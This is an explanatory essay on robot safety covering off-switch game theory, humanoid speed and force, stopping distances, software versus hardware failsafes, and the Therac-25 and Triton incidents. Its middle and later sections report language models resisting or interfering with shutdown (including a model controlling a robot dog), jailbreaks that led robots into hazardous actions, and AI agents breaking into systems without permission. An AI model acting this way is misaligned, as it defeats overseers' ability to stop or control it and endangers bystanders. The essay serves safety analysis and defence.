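Letting the human decide is the robot's best choice, so it has a reason to leave its off switch working. The switch is worth four points to the robot, because the human uses it only when the action would have been a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by letting her decide, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

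People make mistakes, though. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The value of letting her decide becomes

**0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e**

This is better than acting at once, which is worth 2, only if *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her.

In this example, where a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot thinks it is itself. The limit therefore gets stricter as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, it will let the human decide only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time. If it is 99% sure, she has to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

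A machine should sometimes ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a robot to ignore a competent adult if the robot is overconfident or underestimates her.

Later work has generalized the model, but this problem remains. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also warns that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain about what the human wants and knows she is irrational.

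The game also assumes a lot in the robot's favour: that it is trying to do what is good for the human, describes its plan honestly, and waits for her answer. Wiener's fast machine would fail the last condition in practice, because its operator could not understand the plan in time. The game shows that a robot can have a reason to accept an off switch, but somebody still has to build such a robot and check that it is not too sure of itself.

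Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried a different approach, which Thorstad also discusses. They trained simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can make the game last longer by moving onto a certain square. The training rewarded them for having no preference between a short game and a long one. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

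Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. An agent that is truly neutral will choose the short game just as often, however many extra coins a longer game offers. That might be acceptable in a machine that could injure somebody, but it would be hard to sell to a customer who wants the machine to finish its work.

### What tests on language models found

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even with an explicit instruction not to. Thorstad points out that the resistance came largely from one model, Grok 4, and that the tests used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm.

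Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, think that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test, in which a model was told partway through solving some maths problems that it would be shut down. The instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown mattered more. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it suspected the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

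When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and two OpenAI models also complied every time. All three still complied when the instructions added that the model would be wiped and replaced, which should have triggered any survival instinct. They also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

Schlatter and colleagues had tried clarified instructions that worked less well. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed this in their own test, so the exact wording matters. They don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they think this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

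A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, then repeated both experiments on a smaller scale with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 with clarified ones. This supports the DeepMind explanation, at least for that model. But a model that resisted 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never resisting in 100 runs.

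The two research groups disagree less than it first appears. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the behavior to incomplete tasks, and the DeepMind researchers agree that the models were trying to finish a task. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one critic argued that this is what the coffee argument predicts, because the model stays on when it has something to do. The critic added that clearer instructions correct one case without removing the reasoning behind it. The reply was that a goal from an instruction is much less worrying than one the model carries from task to task, because people can change the instruction.

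That reply seems right about the models in these tests, which date from 2025 or earlier. It may not hold for later models, especially if developers train them to pursue longer tasks with less supervision. And a robot that keeps moving because it misunderstood two conflicting orders can injure a bystander just as badly as one with a survival instinct. Clearer orders would prevent the misunderstanding, but only if somebody had foreseen the conflict.

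## Why are robots faster and stronger than people treated as a special danger?

Alt and colleagues, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of robots and similar machines, think the greatest danger of these systems is that they act directly on the world, often irreversibly. If an AI that handles a company's payments sends £5,000 to the wrong supplier, an accountant can usually get the money back, but nobody can undo the blow if an AI swings a metal arm into the accountant's face.

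A robot's speed and strength also limit what people nearby can do about its mistakes. A bystander can step away from a slow machine or hold back a weak one. If the robot is faster and stronger than she is, she may not be able to do either, and if its only stop button is on its back, she has to approach the robot to press it.

For decades, factories have used robot arms that can overpower people, and they have mostly dealt with the danger by putting a fence around the arm. A traditional welding robot also follows fixed rules, so workers can learn where the arm will go next. Mint explains that humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, are harder to predict because the AI that controls them works with statistical likelihoods.

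The new danger comes from removing the barriers between robots and people. Companies want humanoids to work beside people and eventually in their homes, where a robot behind a barrier couldn't do jobs such as helping an old man out of bed. For now, the barriers mostly remain. The robots that the Oregon company Agility has supplied to a car-parts factory, for example, work behind Plexiglas.

A robot can also hurt somebody without being fast or strong. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. It could do this slowly and gently, so limiting its speed or force wouldn't help.

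### How fast and how heavy

On April 19, 2026, a humanoid won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing, running the distance faster than any person ever has (Associated Press, 2026). The robot, called Lightning, came from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor. It was about 1.7 metres tall and found its own way round the course (Smithsonian Magazine, 2026). Another Honor robot ran even faster under remote control (Tao, Chen and Niu, *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, 2026). The other times below come from Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026).

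| Runner | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, winning robot in 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| Jacob Kiplimo, human record | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |
| Lightning, winning robot in 2026 | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| Remote-controlled Honor robot, 2026 | 48:19 | 7.3 m/s |

To stay ahead of Lightning, a person would have to run 100 metres in about 14 seconds. Some people could do that once, but nobody could keep it up for 50 minutes.

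The race shows what a robot built for running can do on a prepared course, not how fast a warehouse robot walks or moves its arms. Robots are also much less reliable than the winning times suggest. In 2025, only six of the 21 starters finished. But the winner's average speed more than tripled in a year, so a safety rule that assumes people can outrun humanoids could soon be out of date.

Humanoids are getting heavier too. The 4NE1, a two-legged robot from the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 80 kilograms, and some other models weigh nearly 90. A moving robot's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so an 80 kg robot at a jogging pace of 3 metres per second carries

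**½ × 80 × 3² = 360 joules**

A 7 kg bowling ball dropped from a little over five metres hits the ground with about the same energy. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a robot that moves twice as fast carries four times as much. At Lightning's average speed, an 80 kg robot would carry about 1,940 joules.

An 80 kg man jogging at 3 metres per second also carries 360 joules, though, and collisions with joggers are rarely fatal. Energy limits how much damage a collision can do, but the injury also depends on how quickly the energy enters the body and over how small an area. A jogger is soft, tries to turn aside, and stops pushing once he feels the impact. A robot may hit with the edge of a metal limb, and its motors may keep pushing. If it traps someone against a wall, it can injure them even at low speed.

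### Brooks on what happens when a robot falls

A walking robot can also injure someone if one of its limbs makes an unplanned movement toward them. The roboticist and iRobot founder Rodney Brooks explains how in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

Tendons in human legs store energy in one step and return it in the next, so walking needs little correction. Today's humanoid robots have stiff legs and keep their balance with powerful electric motors. When a robot starts to tip, the motors put a lot of energy into its legs. If the robot recovers, the legs get rid of the excess by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, the legs no longer have the ground to push against, so the energy flings the metal legs outwards and they hit anything in their way hard.

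Brooks argues that videos of half-size humanoids should not reassure people about full-size ones. Doubling every length in a robot multiplies its volume and mass by eight, so he concludes that a full-size robot needs eight times as much energy to keep its balance. It may need still more, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only fourfold. Engineers would have to make the legs proportionally thicker, which would add more weight.

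Brooks's factor of eight may be too low. It is right if the big robot's legs move at the same speed as the small one's, but if they accelerate at the same rate over twice the distance, they have 16 times the energy.

He advises people to stay at least three metres away from any full-size robot that is walking. He also expects that no regulator will certify humanoids to share spaces with people until somebody designs a much safer way of walking on two legs.

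The physics is convincing, but it doesn't show how often robots will fall or how badly they will hurt people. Brooks offers no measurements of leg speeds or injuries, though he says he was once far too close to Agility's Digit robot when it fell. His own companies have built vacuum cleaners, military robots, factory arms and carts, none of which walks on two legs. In the essay's comments, somebody who seems to work for Agility replied that Digit's motors can now imitate springs, and called two years a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its cage in a factory. Brooks answered that all such timelines seem conservative until they prove too optimistic.

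Companies can also avoid much of the danger by building weaker machines. Brad Porter, the chief executive of Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal that his company's robots have wheels, move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip, which they don't need for pushing carts around a hospital. This solution works well for carts, but a robot that has to lift patients needs enough strength to hurt them.

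### Why a button is often too late

The obvious way to stop a robot is an emergency stop, or E-stop, but a person needs time to use it. An E-stop is a control, usually a red button, that starts a machine's stopping sequence and overrides its other functions.

Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 2 metres per second, and a worker takes 1.25 seconds to notice that something is wrong, reach the stop button and press it. The hand can travel 2.5 metres in that time. If it started half a metre from her head, it would reach it in a quarter of a second, which is roughly how long people take to react to a light when their finger is already on a button. The 1.25 seconds is an assumption, but no plausible figure would let her stop the hand in time.

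She would be safer further away, and safety standards for industrial robots include a formula for how far. It assumes the worst case, in which the person and the robot are moving straight towards each other. Leaving out some margins, the distance needed is

**person's speed × (detection time + stopping time) + robot's speed × detection time + braking distance**

The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, and the robot continues at full speed until something detects the danger, then brakes. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second while a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes half a second to stop, and travels 0.4 metres while braking. If a sensor detects the person in 0.1 seconds, the person and robot need to be about 1.5 metres apart. The last column below shows what happens if the robot has no such sensor and a colleague has to press a button, which again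 takes 1.25 seconds.

| | Sensor, 0.1 s | Colleague with a button, 1.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the person walks | 0.96 m | 2.80 m |
| Distance the robot travels before braking | 0.15 m | 1.88 m |
| Braking distance | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| Separation needed | 1.51 m | 5.08 m |

The full formula adds margins for an outstretched arm and for errors in the sensors' measurements.

A faster robot needs much more room to stop. If its speed doubles to 3 metres per second and its brakes are no stronger, it takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far while braking. The required separation then rises to about 3.7 metres, even with the sensor.

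A person pressing a stop button will often be too late to prevent the first blow, so some limits have to act automatically. For example, a robot can slow down when somebody comes near. But a robot that helps a patient out of bed can't stay 1.5 metres away from him, so it also needs limits on its speed and force while it is touching him. These limits could be software-based or mechanical, since the calculation shows only that they must work without a person's decision.

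The button is still worth having because it can prevent a second blow, free someone pinned against a wall, or stop the robot as it walks steadily towards a staircase.

### The Figure lawsuit

The most detailed public claims about how hard a humanoid can hit come from an unresolved legal dispute. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian company developing humanoids for workplaces and homes. He sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots.

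Gruendel says that in July 2025 he tested how hard the company's F.02 robot could hit. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that, according to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with 20 times the force at which people start to feel pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

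The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee stood beside it. The punch narrowly missed the employee and left a gash about 6 millimetres deep in the stainless-steel door. If this account is accurate, an emergency stop would not have helped, because the employee had no warning. Gruendel says Figure had no system for recording such near misses.

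Gruendel also alleges that Figure neglected the emergency stop. According to Gizmodo's summary of the complaint, he pressed for a button to protect employees who worked near the robots, and the company cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the effort. Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* lists the loss of an E-stop certification among Gruendel's complaints, along with the removal of a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. A robot without the certification can still have a stop button, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it works, and workers may trust it too much.

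Figure dismissed Gruendel on September 2, 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings. He says the company attributed this to a "change in direction". Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Thubron reported in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial.

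Gruendel's job was to measure the robots' dangers, so he had good access to the facts, but he also stands to gain money if a court believes him. The forces he reported are hard to interpret without more detail, because people can tolerate a much harder knock on the thigh than on the face.

A verdict might not settle whether the robot can crack a skull either. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, explains that one of the Californian laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. He could therefore win even if his measurements were wrong, and he could lose with correct measurements because a jury accepted that he was bad at his job.

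### One robot or a million

A robot that punches a refrigerator endangers only the people in the room, but Vermeer and colleagues worry that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. The attacker might be a hostile state or an AI that people had lost control of. Either could exploit a vulnerability shared by many robots to give them all harmful instructions.

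Vermeer and colleagues describe how such an attack might unfold at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones would carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Driverless cars would block the roads, keeping emergency services out, and driverless trains would block the railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs could be slow if robots had taken over much of the work and few people still knew how to do it.

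This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and it depends on AI and robots much more capable than today's. Most of the damage comes from explosives and the number of machines. A drone too weak to hurt anyone by hitting them could still carry a bomb, so the threat doesn't require robots that can outrun or overpower people. It does require many robots to share a vulnerability that makes them all dangerous at the same time.

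If a million robots each have a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous malfunction on any given day, and the malfunctions are unrelated, about one robot will go wrong each day, and an ambulance can deal with the result. If the only risk is instead a bad update that reaches every robot, with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day, the average is still one dangerous robot a day. But centuries would pass without a malfunction, and then a million robots would go wrong on the same day, causing far more injuries than ambulances could handle.

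Safeguards designed for one robot may not be enough on such a day. A bystander can press the button on the robot in front of her, but not on a million others. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may require people to go into many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If every robot were always connected to a network, the maker could stop them all remotely, but attackers could also use the connection to get in. Automatic limits that an update cannot change would at least work in every robot at once, although a cap on force would do nothing about the explosives.

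### The injury record so far

The safety record of humanoid robots is much better than talk of fractured skulls might suggest. As of July 2026, makers of humanoids said they knew of nobody killed or seriously hurt by one, according to Mint. There had been some alarming incidents, including a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

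The record is also short, and it comes from companies that benefit from a clean one. The machines have only recently begun to enter workplaces, and some work in cages, so few people have spent much time within reach of one. If other companies also fail to record near misses, as Gruendel says Figure did, they may not know how close their robots have come to hurting someone. Robots without modern AI have killed people. In 1979, a machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker named Robert Williams.

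Suppose humanoids had worked near people for a total of 10,000 robot-years without seriously injuring anybody. By a standard rule of statistics, the true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries a year for every 10,000 robots. Researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley project a billion humanoids by 2050. At three injuries per 10,000 robots, they would seriously injure 300,000 people a year. The true rate could be far lower, but 10,000 robot-years without a serious injury would not be enough to show it.

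Robots may also prevent injuries. Wei Ding, chief executive of Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for construction sites and mines, told the Wall Street Journal in the story that Mint republished that working close to toxic chemicals and heavy machinery is very dangerous for people. A fair count should include the accidents avoided when robots take over such jobs, as well as any injuries caused by too much caution. If safety rules made robots so slow or expensive that employers kept sending people into mines, the rules could cause more injuries than they prevented.

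## Why not rely on software to keep a robot under control?

Software is the cheapest way to limit a robot. A program can cap the speed of an arm, restrict the force of its motors or keep the robot out of part of a room, and the maker can change those limits later without replacing any parts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats such limits as a normal complement to hardware such as shock-absorbing joints. If a language model controls the robot, its developers have usually also trained it to refuse harmful requests.

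People who want a robot to have a hardware failsafe as well as software controls give four reasons. The software may share faults with the system it guards, testing cannot rule out rare failures, attackers can subvert the software, and an AI may be able to gain access to its own controls.

### One bug in two machines

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

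The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times as much current at a metal target to make X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target in place.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented the machine from running in an unsafe arrangement. Its computer was mostly a convenience. When Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) designed the Therac-25, it moved many of these safety checks into software and left out some of the hardware. It also reused parts of the older software.

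In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected it, but the program was still setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. Only part of the program registered the correction, so the turntable moved into position for electrons while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed far too low a dose, and she pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months afterwards. Three weeks after his overdose, the same thing happened to another patient in Tyler, who also died.

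Leveson and Turner recount that Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, eventually found the same bug in his Therac-20. The machine had been blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. Students make a lot of typing mistakes, and certain ways of correcting them set off the bug. The bug killed two people in Texas, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

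The two machines had the same software error, and the one with independent hardware hurt nobody. Accidents rarely allow such a clear comparison. The hardware had also hidden the error, so the old software looked safer than it was when AECL reused it.

AECL was far too confident in its software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified the machine and claimed an improvement of at least 100,000 times. The Tyler deaths followed, and in January 1987 a different bug caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it was zero, the program skipped its check of the turntable. AECL finally added independent hardware, including a circuit that detects an unsafe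 level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse.

One could reply that this was simply bad software. A single programmer wrote it with very little documentation, and AECL tested it mostly as part of the whole machine. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software alone, because AECL also failed to follow up on reports of injuries. A more careful company could put the safety checks in a separate program, written by a different team and running on its own computer.

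Having separate teams write the safety software would help, but perhaps less than one would hope. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that when the required reliability is very high, nobody can show by experiment that separately written programs fail independently. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, not from mistakes in the code. Suppose a robot is required to stop when it detects a standing person within a metre, and nobody has considered a person lying on the floor. Two teams could both implement that requirement perfectly, and both programs would let the robot run over someone lying in its path.

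A hardware designer who works from the same requirement will make the same mistake. AECL's new circuit was valuable because it measured the radiation directly instead of relying on the program's report of how it had set up the machine.

### What a clean test record can prove

People will reasonably start to trust a robot's software if it runs for a long time without a dangerous failure. The statistical rule used earlier to estimate humanoid injuries shows how much trust that record justifies.

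Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). This falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than

**3 ÷ N**

To show that a robot has at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours, they therefore need 30 million hours without one.

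| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 robots running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 failure per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The middle target isn't excessive, since a million robots that met it and ran nonstop would still have a dangerous failure about every ten hours between them. If a single failure occurs during the test for that target, the engineers need about 47 million hours instead of 30 million to support the same claim. The target in the last row is roughly what regulators expect of an airliner's most critical systems.

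Self-driving cars have the same problem. They would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as American drivers, according to RAND's report *Driving to Safety*, as cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Testing works much better for common harms. American drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, by RAND's figures, so by the same formula the cars would need only about four million miles without an injury. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

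Updates make this worse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts a test as evidence of reliability only if it used the same version of the software. It says data from earlier versions are probably unusable for machine-learned parts, because people cannot explain those parts well enough to know what has changed. Suppose a company updates its 1,000 robots every 30 days and restarts its count of operating hours each time. It never collects more than 720,000 hours on one version, which can show at best that the rate is below one failure per 240,000 hours, about 42 times the middle target.

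The best reply is that engineers know much more about a robot than how long it has run. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines evidence about how a company designed and checked a system with the number of hours the system has run.

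A simplified example shows how much testing this can save. Suppose the software may contain a fault that would cause one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers relying on the test record alone would need three million failure-free hours to rule it out with 95% confidence. If design reviews had already made them 90% sure that the fault was absent, they would need about 750,000 hours to reach 95%. But if the reviews justified only 50% confidence, they would need about 2.9 million hours, almost as many as with no reviews. The saving therefore depends on how good the reviews are, and AECL was very confident in its own reviews.

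With similar methods, a company can reuse some evidence after an update. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a paper on autonomous vehicles, argues that reusing all the old evidence would make people overconfident, while discarding it all would be wasteful. The company can also release its robots in stages, an approach that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes for cars. A small fleet limits the harm from an early failure, and its record then helps justify a larger fleet.

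The formula applies to hardware too. If engineers knew nothing about a brake except its test record, they would need 30 million hours of testing. But a simple brake has few ways to fail, and engineers can test each one. It can also stay the same for ten years while the robot's software changes every month. The objection is therefore to complexity and frequent change, and much of it wouldn't apply to a short safety program that nobody updates.

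### When somebody wants the software to fail

Hours of testing provide very little evidence that software will withstand attackers, who look for the one situation in which it fails and then create it.

Jailbreaking means getting an AI to ignore the rules its developers trained into it. In 2024, a team led by University of Pennsylvania researchers built an automated jailbreaking program and tried it on a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a simulated self-driving car, all of which used language models. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the program succeeded every time against all three.

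Those models are now old. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes newer tests in which robots refused openly violent commands, but Barez and his American colleagues still manipulated them into hazardous behaviour without touching the hardware. The article gives no success rates. Barez also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), and GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes the jailbreaks in that paper to earlier research. It's therefore hard to tell how much of this evidence is about current models.

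A study that used almost no trickery gives better figures for current models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or stabbing a baby doll. The models refused 73% of the time when users asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated pair of robot arms, depending on how they gave the arms commands.

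The researchers then tried six of the models on real robot arms. The models refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the position of the robot's grippers, and 41% of the 252 in which they directed its joints. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

Errors in recognizing objects explain some of this, since two models mistook the doll for a bag. But Sun and colleagues also gave the models a list of the objects in front of them. With that list, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text conversations but in none of the trials where they controlled the simulated arms. On the real robot, the models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models bring up these dangers in text.

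The study used only one wording for each task, and the stabbing task involved a doll, not a person. Still, the models had been trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and much of that training did not carry over to moving a robot arm.

A robot needn't depend on the model's own refusals, because a separate program can check each plan before the robot acts. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes one such program, RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate safety rules into formal logic for the current scene and then checks the robot's plan against that logic. Another program adjusts a robot's planned path as little as possible to keep it from passing too close to something. These checks should be harder to trick than a chatbot, but they are also software, and somebody can attack them too.

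In 2017 attackers installed malicious code, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These were separate computers used only to shut the process down if it became dangerous, and the attackers reached them through the plant's network. Each controller had a physical key switch and should have rejected new programs while the key was in its normal running position. But staff had left the key in the position that allows programming.

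The attack came to light by accident, when a mismatch between a controller's duplicate processors triggered a shutdown and investigators found the code. Nobody was hurt, and what the attackers planned to do next is uncertain.

This case provides evidence for both sides. Putting the safety software on separate computers didn't keep the attackers out, because the network connection that let the plant reprogram those computers also let the attackers do it. But the controllers' own checks exposed the attack, and turning a key might have prevented it. The key was only a partial hardware safeguard, because software in the controller had to read its position, and Triton, once running, could accept commands whatever position the key was in.

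### An AI that can reach its own controls

A robot's AI may be able to interfere with the software meant to stop it. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. The stop button worked through software, so the trials did not test a hardware cut-off.

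Engineers can put the stop program on another computer and give the AI no permission to change it. That would probably have been enough for the robot dog. As with the text-only shutdown tests, a model may interfere with a shutdown simply because it is trying to finish its task, and it might not look for another way if the easy one were blocked.

But software enforces permissions too, and some AI systems are good at getting round them. The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents, suggests that AI can already break into computers it has no permission to use. Even a robot that folds laundry may have an AI that knows far more about computers than the job requires. The robot arms in Sun and colleagues' study, for example, ran on general-purpose models, the kind that people also use for programming.

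### What only software can do

A bumper that stops a robot on contact reacts the same way to a child and to a cardboard box. If the robot has to unload boxes from a lorry, it will keep stopping for no reason, and if it meets a child, it will stop only after hitting her. To treat the two differently, the robot has to interpret its camera images, and only software can do that.

Some dangers can't be detected from a robot's movements alone. Barez notes that pouring boiling water from a kettle takes the same motion whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A limit on force also wouldn't prevent the danger from the can on the burner in Sun and colleagues' study, or from the knife handed to a toddler. For these dangers, a program that can assess the situation may be the only safeguard other than a person watching.

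Even people who distrust the AI need software for part of their solution. Barez wants each robot to have a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter. The brake can be purely mechanical, but the zones have to move with people, so a program has to track where they are.

Certified safety software also has a long record. To certify a program, an independent assessor checks how a company specified, wrote and tested it. Airline pilots have controlled the Airbus A320 through computers since 1988. Driverless trains have run on line 14 of the Paris Metro since 1998, using safety software that engineers mathematically proved matches its specification. Both the aircraft and the metro line have good safety records.

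There have been exceptions. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a program repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The program did what its designers had specified, which fits Leveson's finding about flawed requirements.

This record comes mostly from programs with precise specifications. Engineers can define exactly when two trains are too close together, but nobody can define as exactly what a child looks like to a camera. Software that can tell a child from a box therefore has a weaker record.

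The chipmaker Nvidia wants to connect the two kinds. Its safety framework for robots, Halos, combines several systems so that if one misreads a situation, another can override it, according to Business Report. Amit Goel, a senior director of robotics at Nvidia, said in the story Mint republished that the computer responsible for safety cannot work alone because "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often".

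If a safety computer working alone detects something half a metre from the robot's hand, it has to stop the robot in case it is a person. If the task computer can identify the object as the box the robot is about to lift, the robot can keep working. But the task computer could send the same message if it misidentified a child as a box or if an attacker controlled it. Using these messages makes the robot more useful, but it also makes the safety computer less independent of the task computer.

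Engineers could let messages from the task computer make the robot more careful but never less careful. A report of a child would then slow the robot down, while a report of a box would change nothing. This keeps the safeguard independent, but the robot would again stop for boxes, the problem the exchange was meant to solve.

### Which objections survive?

All four objections apply to rules trained into an AI model. The same network chooses an action and checks whether it is acceptable, so the rules are not a separate safeguard. Developers change these models often, researchers have repeatedly got round their rules, and Sun and colleagues found that the rules can fail even without an attack.

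These objections apply much less to a short, fixed safety program on its own computer. Engineers can inspect it thoroughly and then leave it unchanged, which answers much of the objection about testing. If changing the program requires opening the robot and connecting a cable, remote attackers and the robot's own AI will also find it much harder to reach. Each connection the maker adds, whether for updates or for the kind of exchange Goel wants, weakens that protection.

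Even then, the objection about shared faults applies, because the program may use the same sensors or the same mistaken requirement as the controller it guards. A hardware safeguard can have both weaknesses too. The Therac accidents are therefore better evidence that a safeguard should be independent of the controller than that it should be hardware, although hardware is often the simplest way to achieve independence.

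The fourth premise of the argument for failsafes is that software controls are not enough for a fast, strong robot. This premise is therefore well supported if the software is an AI model's own training. It is less well supported if the software is a separate safety program, especially one that people have used unchanged for years, but few humanoids have been at work long enough to have such a program.

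## How does a hardware failsafe stop a machine?

The fifth premise of the argument is that engineers can build a safeguard that works independently of a robot's software. Factories have used such safeguards for decades. The most familiar is the emergency stop on a robot arm. When somebody presses the red button, the stop signal passes through two electrical circuits, a relay, and the electronics that power the motor, and then a brake usually engages.

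### From the button to the motor

An engineer could wire an emergency stop like a doorbell, so that pressing the button completes a circuit and the current signals the robot arm to stop. But if the wire broke, nobody would know until the button failed in an emergency.

The contacts in a robot arm's emergency stop button are normally closed, so current flows through them until the button is pressed. The arm can move only while the current flows. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and interrupts the current, which stops the arm. A cut wire or a dead power supply has the same effect. In *What are the attributes of an emergency stop pushbutton?*, Dahlen calls normally closed contacts a critical requirement because they allow continuous monitoring. On arms from the Danish company Universal Robots, a cut wire in the emergency-stop circuit removes the power at once, according to the company's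 *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. The drawback is that a loose wire can halt a production line when nobody is in danger.

Some faults keep the current flowing when it should stop. A surge can weld the emergency stop button's contacts together, or a forklift can crush a cable so that its wires touch. The button therefore has two sets of contacts on separate circuits, and either circuit can stop the arm. The forum post *Why Emergency Stop push button use two Normally Closed (NC) contacts* explains that if one contact welds shut, the other still breaks its circuit.

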